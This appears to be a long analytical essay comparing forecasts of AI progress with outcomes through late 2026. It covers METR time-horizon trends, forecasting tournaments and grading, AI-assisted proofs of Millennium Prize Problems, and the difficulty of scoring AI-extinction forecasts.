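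The panel's median forecast, an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, implies a doubling about every seven months. Earlier that April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours. The panel's median was thus well below what the recent trend implied. Extrapolating the trend had also been at least as accurate as the tournament's median forecast.

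METR's later figures support the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that those of public models had reached up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts for 80% success. But even at the slower rate of 4.5 months per doubling, the 80% time horizon would have passed 6 hours in late September.

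Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI more than experts have. They were the more sceptical group in the tournament, but by spring 2026 their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Panellists also rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs to 10. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters' expected rating rose by 0.39 and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at updating on evidence, but these later updates do little for someone who needed a forecast in 2022.

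### One misjudged pace, or many separate errors?

The benchmark, olympiad, virology and time-horizon forecasts all erred in the same direction. If each of the eight forecasts had been equally likely to be too high or too low, and the outcomes had been independent, the probability of all eight missing in that direction would have been 1 in 256. But the outcomes were not independent, because models from the same few companies determined all of them.

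How much credit the experts deserve for outperforming the superforecasters depends on how closely related the tournament's four AI questions were. If the questions were unrelated, each group's probabilities for the four outcomes can be multiplied together, and the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four questions were really one question asked four ways, the fair comparison is the typical ratio on a single question, about 2.8, which is weak evidence. The truth is somewhere between, probably nearer the lower figure.

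Some of the common causes are visible in the forecasts. Participants in the tournament also estimated how fast spending on the largest AI training runs would grow. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their answers with those of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. Superforecasters expected growth of 6.4% to 11% a year and experts 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91.4%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by about 1.4, while growth of 34% to 91.4% multiplies it by about 2.4 to 7. Forecasters who expected spending to grow so slowly would naturally expect slow progress on every benchmark.

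Todd's own forecasts were also too low, and he identifies two shared mistakes in them. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores too literally, an error that affects forecasts for every new and difficult benchmark at once. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because steady improvement tends to follow a straight line in the log odds of a correct answer, not in the score. For example, if a model starts at 2% and its log odds rise by 1.5 every six months, it scores 8% after six months, then 29%, 65% and 89%. Someone who draws a straight line through 2% and 8% expects a score of 28% after two years instead of 89%.

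Misjudging the overall pace of AI progress doesn't explain all of the forecasters' errors, because some errors were much larger than others. The Millennium problem took about a ninth of the time that researchers expected in 2023, while Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Generative AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, not far above the 4% that most panellists expected. Forecasters seem to have made one large error about what models can do, another specific to mathematics, and much smaller ones about how quickly people would use the models.

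Some forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that expected very rapid progress, made detailed predictions for the following months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic, because what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. His scoring is informal and relies on forecasts he chose himself, but by that scoring, actual progress fell between the panel's forecasts and the companies', and closer to the companies'.

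A shared cause also means one new piece of evidence can move a whole set of forecasts. When METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their dates for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

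The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The questions on hydrogen and carbon capture also come due again that year, and their answers will depend on costs and policies that have little to do with the speed of AI progress. Scores on these two topics would show whether the experts have a real advantage or just expect more change from every technology.

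## Extrapolating measured AI progress

In spring 2026, a forecaster who extended METR's trend would have come closer to the next measurement than the median member of the expert panel did. Forecasters now extend that trend to predict much larger changes, including the automation of programming and of AI research. How far they can extend it depends first on what METR measures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

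METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 of them, from looking up a fact to training a classifier. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically tried each task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timing and used an expert's value instead. It then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve that links success to task length:

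ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero, and the 80% time horizon is the value that makes it 1.39.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A logistic curve in the base-2 logarithm of task length that fits both figures has a slope, β, of about 0.57. By this curve, GPT-5 should pass 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% time horizon and 24% of tasks four times as long.

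METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon may not be able to do two hours of an employee's work, because the people METR times come to each task with little context, as a new hire would, and someone who knew the project would be faster.

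To find a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the time horizon against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. They estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. An exponential curve fitted the data better than a linear or hyperbolic one. They could not usefully fit an S-shaped curve because growth had not begun to slow, so the data could not show where it would level off.

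The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task's human time is too long by the same proportion, all the points on the chart rise together and the slope stays the same. The slope would change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true growth would be faster.

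### From one hour to 27

Suppose the best time horizon in March 2025 was one hour. METR published its latest measurement 20 months later, on November 20, 2026. With a doubling time of d months, the forecast for that date is 2^(20/d) hours.

| | Doublings in 20 months | 50% time horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |
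| METR's measurement | 4.8 | up to 27 hours |

The measurement implies a doubling about every 4.2 months. The forecast from the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the one from the 3.6-month trend was too high by a factor of 1.7. In March 2025, forecasters had only the seven-month trend and a warning that growth might have sped up, because METR did not estimate the 3.6-month trend until November 2026.

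The comparison is loose because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new and harder tasks. METR had warned in May that the old set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In January it had also increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimates for individual models moved somewhat, but the doubling time since 2019 was still about six and a half months (METR, 2026).

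On the rough assumption that the November change shifted the level by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the comparable time horizon would lie between 12 and 62 hours, and the doubling time between 3.4 and 5.6 months. Even a doubling time of 5.6 months would be faster than the seven-month trend.

The same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI from the data, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, so models crossed the easier range before 2025. Time horizons kept doubling at least as fast afterwards, which suggests that the models' underlying ability was improving faster than before.

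### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, asked people to forecast a wider range of measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Level given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
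|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
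| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than those of the 2022 tournament, though the lead time was only a year. Four of the five were too low, two only slightly. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% before the organisers updated their reference figures. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had not extrapolated past scores and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting results that made their models look dangerous.

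Forecasters were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point. Its $4.7 billion baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same multiple to the true total gives about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

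Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

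Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in their benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, so optimism alone doesn't seem to explain the good forecasts.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that AI progress up to the end of 2025 had averaged 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Revenue grew faster than predicted, but "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, fell well short of the prediction. In comments on the grading, the group said it had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025, before METR published a study of it. Uplift at the end of that year was about what the group had thought it was at the start.

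The scenario's steepest curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right about the date, since the best model was still at 1.5 hours in April 2026. But in May, METR measured 3.1 hours, more than seven times GPT-5's figure nine months earlier. The curve was too early, though growth as fast as it implied was plausible.

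### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on January 14. The best model then had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of December, and she set her median at 24 because recent progress looked faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

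METR's November figure fits the January forecast better. At 3.6 months per doubling, 27 hours would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within Cotra's original range and far below 100. The new tasks are harder, so the same models might have done better on the tasks she had in mind. Still, her revision relied partly on a very noisy measurement. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would have implied almost no progress since November 2025. She had also seen agents complete some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

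In January she had also named ten milestones, an easier and a harder one for each of five kinds of task. She gave the easier ones about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%. She scored them on August 13 in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had played a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a simple story game. She also counted one of the harder milestones, a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, as met in spirit. AI had not organised a 100-guest wedding, and she was unsure whether it could run a child's birthday party.

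Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her conclusion relies mostly on how far ahead mathematics was and how close some of the remaining milestones seemed, because the count alone doesn't show a speedup that large. She counted four of the ten milestones by August 13. About 3.7 would be expected by then if each had a constant daily chance of arriving that matched her probabilities. She also noted that she had picked milestones that were easy to specify, and that such milestones are disproportionately easy for AI.

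### From a trend to a date

A trend gives a date only if the forecaster decides what level counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Project's model estimates when AI companies will build an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It projects effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. It then estimates how effective compute translates into a measured ability, such as the time horizon, and when that ability will reach the required level. As AI does more of the research, effective compute grows faster, which brings the date forward.

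Nobody knows which time horizon amounts to automated coding. The table shows how much this matters, starting from 27 hours.

| Required 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 67 months |

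The shape of the curve matters as much. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the model's projected time horizon reaches ten working years in 23 months instead of 34, and becomes infinite after 36. One argument for this seemingly absurd result is that an AI that can notice and fix all its own mistakes could finish a task of any length, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones.

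In August 2026 the group added two other measures to the model, AI company revenue and uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one must then go from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives about May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32 adds less than four months, so the choice of threshold matters less than it does for time horizons. The current uplift matters a great deal, though. The wait is 33 months with an uplift of 1.2, the upper end of what METR's study found, and 13 months with an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

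The group's dates moved little until November. In February it expected full automation of coding between late 2027 and mid-2029, and in August it moved those dates only slightly closer. In November METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

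Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those simulations for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and it happens, the model is probably wrong somewhere. Filtering keeps the simulations with the most extreme settings but can't correct a mistake they all share. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

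The METR estimate is hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public part includes a chart of a few models' scores on an index of general ability. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that these scores also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

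Whether the acceleration compounds or is a single jump matters for any longer forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

### When a trend misleads

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models have solved nearly all of it. METR's early 2026 set had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The confidence interval for its time horizon was so wide because it failed too few tasks to show where its limit lay. On benchmarks scored by percentage, scores level off instead. The AI Digest forecasters expected 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, but Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had, between them, solved only 87% of the problems.

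Very long tasks pose a further problem because some can be divided up. A software project that might take one person six months could take a team much less time. If AI agents can divide work in the same way, their time horizons could jump without a matching jump in ability, as Cotra pointed out in March.

A trend can also stay accurate while its measure becomes less relevant to what people want to know. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, 50% time horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's. The author had expected a factor of four. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep trying until it passes them.

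Data on ordinary work inside AI companies, by contrast, suggest much shorter time horizons than extrapolation does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolated 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. The ratios it gives imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The 26.7 hours overstates METR's trend, since 3.1 hours in May, doubling every 3.6 months, gives about 6.4 hours by September. But even 6.4 hours is about 30 times OpenAI's figure.

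Part of the gap may come from requests that no AI could fulfil. If 15% of them were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% time horizon by a factor of about 5.5, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Tests of judgement also support Naam's general point. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that none of six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met its standard for employees.

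Finally, the growth rate can change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The first estimate of the faster rate rested on only six data points. Suppose six models come out two months apart, time horizons double every four months, and each measurement is typically off by half a doubling. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time would then run from 2.4 to 12 months.

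The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, when a doubling every 3.6 months still amounted to a tenfold increase a year. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, but warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. The faster trend is only about two years old, and the error from misjudging a trend grows in proportion to the lead time, so it is a weak basis for forecasts much more than two years ahead.

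## One event and several methods: AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

METR's measure has no level that corresponds to proving a famous theorem, so no trend line gave a date for the AI results that settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute set the problems in 2000, and mathematicians had previously solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Despite having little precedent to go on, an expert panel, superforecasters, markets, a public platform and an AI forecaster all made numerical forecasts in advance.

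On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

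### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The earliest date it asked about was 2027. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

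Panellists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts often argued that AI would need entirely new architectures, or pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

That base rate alone would have produced much the same forecasts for the earlier dates. One solution in 25 years is a 4% chance per year, or about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's answers differ clearly from these figures only for 2040. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, thought the base rate was lower, because the problems are on average about 100 years old. One solution in 700 problem-years (seven problems times 100 years) would give the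 six remaining problems a combined chance of about 4% by the end of 2030.

Mayland nevertheless forecast 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, as he explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median superforecaster gave 20.5% for 2030 and the median expert 20.4%. Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland most, and he thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. He gave only 2% for 2027 because of Clay's rules for awarding the prize.

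Hassabis was off by about two months on the date and wrong about the company. A play-money question, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, required a solution from DeepMind's own team, so someone who bet on it because they trusted his timing could still lose.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected slower progress. In November 2025 they gave a 38% chance on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On related questions, their median date was September 2031 for the next solution of any kind and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Only 61 people had answered the first of these related questions, and 21 the second.

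### The last months before the Riemann proof

The Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and was 2035 a week before the announcement (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The word "additional" suggests that they answered after the Navier–Stokes result.

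Claude gave the lowest forecast, a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its log score is 7.60 (lower is better), compared with 2.30 for a forecast of 10% and 0.69 for one of 50%. If the window ran to the end of the year, it opened the day after Alpöge's announcement, so the person asking probably knew the answer. Claude reviewed its errors and concluded that the main one was not treating the question as evidence that a proof might already exist.

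The forecast also implied too slow a rate of proof for 2026. A 0.05% chance every 40 days amounts to one proof in about 220 years, which is a fair rate for human mathematicians. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. At that pace, a typical problem on the list had about an 8% chance of being resolved in any 40 days. The Riemann hypothesis was harder than most, and the count came out after the proof, but OpenAI had released 706 mathematical results in October. At a constant rate, even the Metaculus median of 2035 implies about a 0.9% chance over 40 days, 18 times Claude's figure.

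Two older Metaculus forecasts did well on easier questions:

- Forecasters gave a 1% chance on a question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline at the end of June 2025. No AI had solved one by then, so the log score is 0.01.
- On Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, they gave 92% that any proof by 2100 would show the hypothesis to be true rather than false, which scores 0.08. They had a good idea of the answer but not of when it would come.

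### What counts as solved

Scores for the panel's 2025 forecasts depend on when a problem counts as solved. Mayland read the question as requiring recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Clay awarded the Poincaré prize in 2010, more than seven years after the solver put his proof online (Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)).

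The table gives the average log score across the panel's three dates under three assumptions about recognition.

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 | Score if the 2026 proofs count at once | Score if Clay recognises one in 2029 | Score if Clay recognises one in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
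| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mayland scores worse than the median expert if the proofs count immediately, and better if they count only after Clay's decision. His 2% was a forecast about the prize rules, and it may well prove right. The first two score columns also make cautious forecasters look worse because of the bias Lehmann described, since we could score the 2040 question 14 or 11 years early only if the answer was "yes".

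The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and defended the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluation. It kept the existing principles, which are correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Clay has neither refused the prize nor announced a special delay. The computer check settles correctness, but understanding will take longer. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. If he is right, a 2029 award looks early.

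Other parts of the wording could matter too. AI would count as having "substantially assisted" only if five specialists agreed that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate 940-page draft of a Riemann proof, written without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if it holds up, some specialists might doubt that AI was necessary. The Navier–Stokes result meets the Clay problem as written, but Scientific American reports that it relies on a forcing element missing from the problem as many experts imagine it, so some mathematicians may call it a loophole.

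A question that requires AI to work alone is harder to satisfy. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together, and Alpöge guided the early stages of the Riemann proof. Neither result clearly satisfies Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2025, 16 Metaculus forecasters gave a 27.8% chance that its conditions would be met before 2030. The median expert gave a lower chance, 20%, on the looser question, even though it had a later deadline. Differences between the two groups evidently affected the forecasts more than differences in wording.

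A small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, counts a proof only if it is peer-reviewed and published in a prestigious journal. Traders put the chance of no proof at 86% in October 2025 and 75% in February 2026. Those who bet on no proof could still win if journals do not finish reviewing 17 million lines of code before the deadline.

### How little one event can prove

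If one forecaster gave an event a 50% chance and another gave it 10%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the first by five to one. Someone who had thought the second ten times as likely to be the better judge should still favour the second by two to one. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave almost the same chance for 2030, so we learn almost nothing from the outcome about which group forecasts better. The second proof is weaker evidence than an independent test would be, because both proofs came from the same rapid improvement in AI.

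A single event can count much more heavily against an extreme forecast. Claude gave 0.05% to the same 40 days, so the likelihood ratio is 200 to one in favor of a forecaster who gave them 10%.

One correct forecast is also a poor guide to whether the next will be correct. Computational Complexity (2022), a blog, recounts that the mathematician Larry Washington had made a correct prediction about Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles finished proving in the mid-1990s. When asked about the Riemann hypothesis, Washington told the blogger, who is about ten years younger, "In your lifetime but not in mine." Both seemed to be in good health, so he evidently expected a long wait. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that someone would resolve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. A popular blog has enough readers that one of them will usually have made the right bet.

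### Old forecasts, company secrets and real mistakes

Some of the apparent error on Metaculus came from people who had not updated their answers. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters' real expectation just before the proof was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The superforecasters' 10% was fairly recent, so old answers can't explain it. But that forecast may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

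Companies also had information that forecasters didn't. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started its agents on August 28 and had a solution within 88 hours, so its staff knew the answer about a week before the public did. Alpöge's timeline for Riemann begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with a proof of a more general version on November 16, four days before his announcement. Little of this information seems to have reached the markets. The Polymarket price that Williams charts moved so sharply on the news that he saw no need to mark the date.

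Secrecy of this kind matters a great deal for a 40-day forecast but very little for one made in 2025, when there was no proof to hide. It also has a slower effect, because both companies used models that the public could not try, so outsiders judged AI's mathematical ability from weaker systems.

Forecasters still had useful public evidence. AI had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to a band around the line where the hypothesis places them. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away. He cited this result and advised against being sure that it was.

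The panellists' clearest mistakes were in their reasoning. Some thought AI would need a new architecture to solve a Millennium problem, but language models solved one within about a year. Others relied on the record since 2000, a base rate from before AI could do research mathematics. Experts in the field were also surprised. In June 2026 the number theorist Andrew Sutherland joked in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

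### From 5% to over 50% in a week

After the Riemann proof, traders on Kalshi turned to P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which is still open. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week, the market's implied probability that someone would resolve it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%.

To justify that rise, a Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if someone resolves P versus NP by the deadline as if nobody does. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction but thinks the price should have been above 5% beforehand. He also thinks the 16% price for a verified solution within 37 days was too high. If that rate held, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 85%, so the two prices are consistent only if traders expected an announcement very soon.

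The jump doesn't prove that the 5% price was irrational. If prices are accurate, contracts that reach 50% pay out half the time, so a contract at 5% can reach 50% at most one time in ten. The writer Patrick McKenzie, who publicised the jump, said he had not traded, partly because he had no better private sources than the typical buyer. Other outsiders have the same reason to stay away when a few companies may already know the answer, so the price reflects fewer people's judgement.

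## Forecasts of AI risk that cannot yet be scored

Researchers can score forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis now that a proof exists, but they cannot yet score forecasts that AI will kill much or all of humanity. Such events are rare or unprecedented, most of the deadlines are decades away, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Researchers have collected these forecasts anyway and have tried several substitutes for an outcome.

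### What the 2022 tournament estimated

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances of two kinds of disaster by 2100. A "catastrophe" would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a later report by the institute. The experts in the first two rows specialize in AI, and those in the last two come from all the fields in the tournament.

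| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

If humanity is still here in 2100, we will have learned very little about which group was right about AI. The experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to one. Scott Alexander makes the same point in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. If about 110 independent risks with the same forecasts all failed to happen, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by 20 to one.

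The estimates also depend on the format people use. In a survey of the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. In a comment on the announcement, one of the institute's employees expected the format to matter less for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

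A single probability may also be the wrong way to express ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Forecasters could similarly give a lower and an upper figure for AI risk. That would be more candid than giving a single number, but the forecast would be even harder to score, because a wide enough range can never be wrong.

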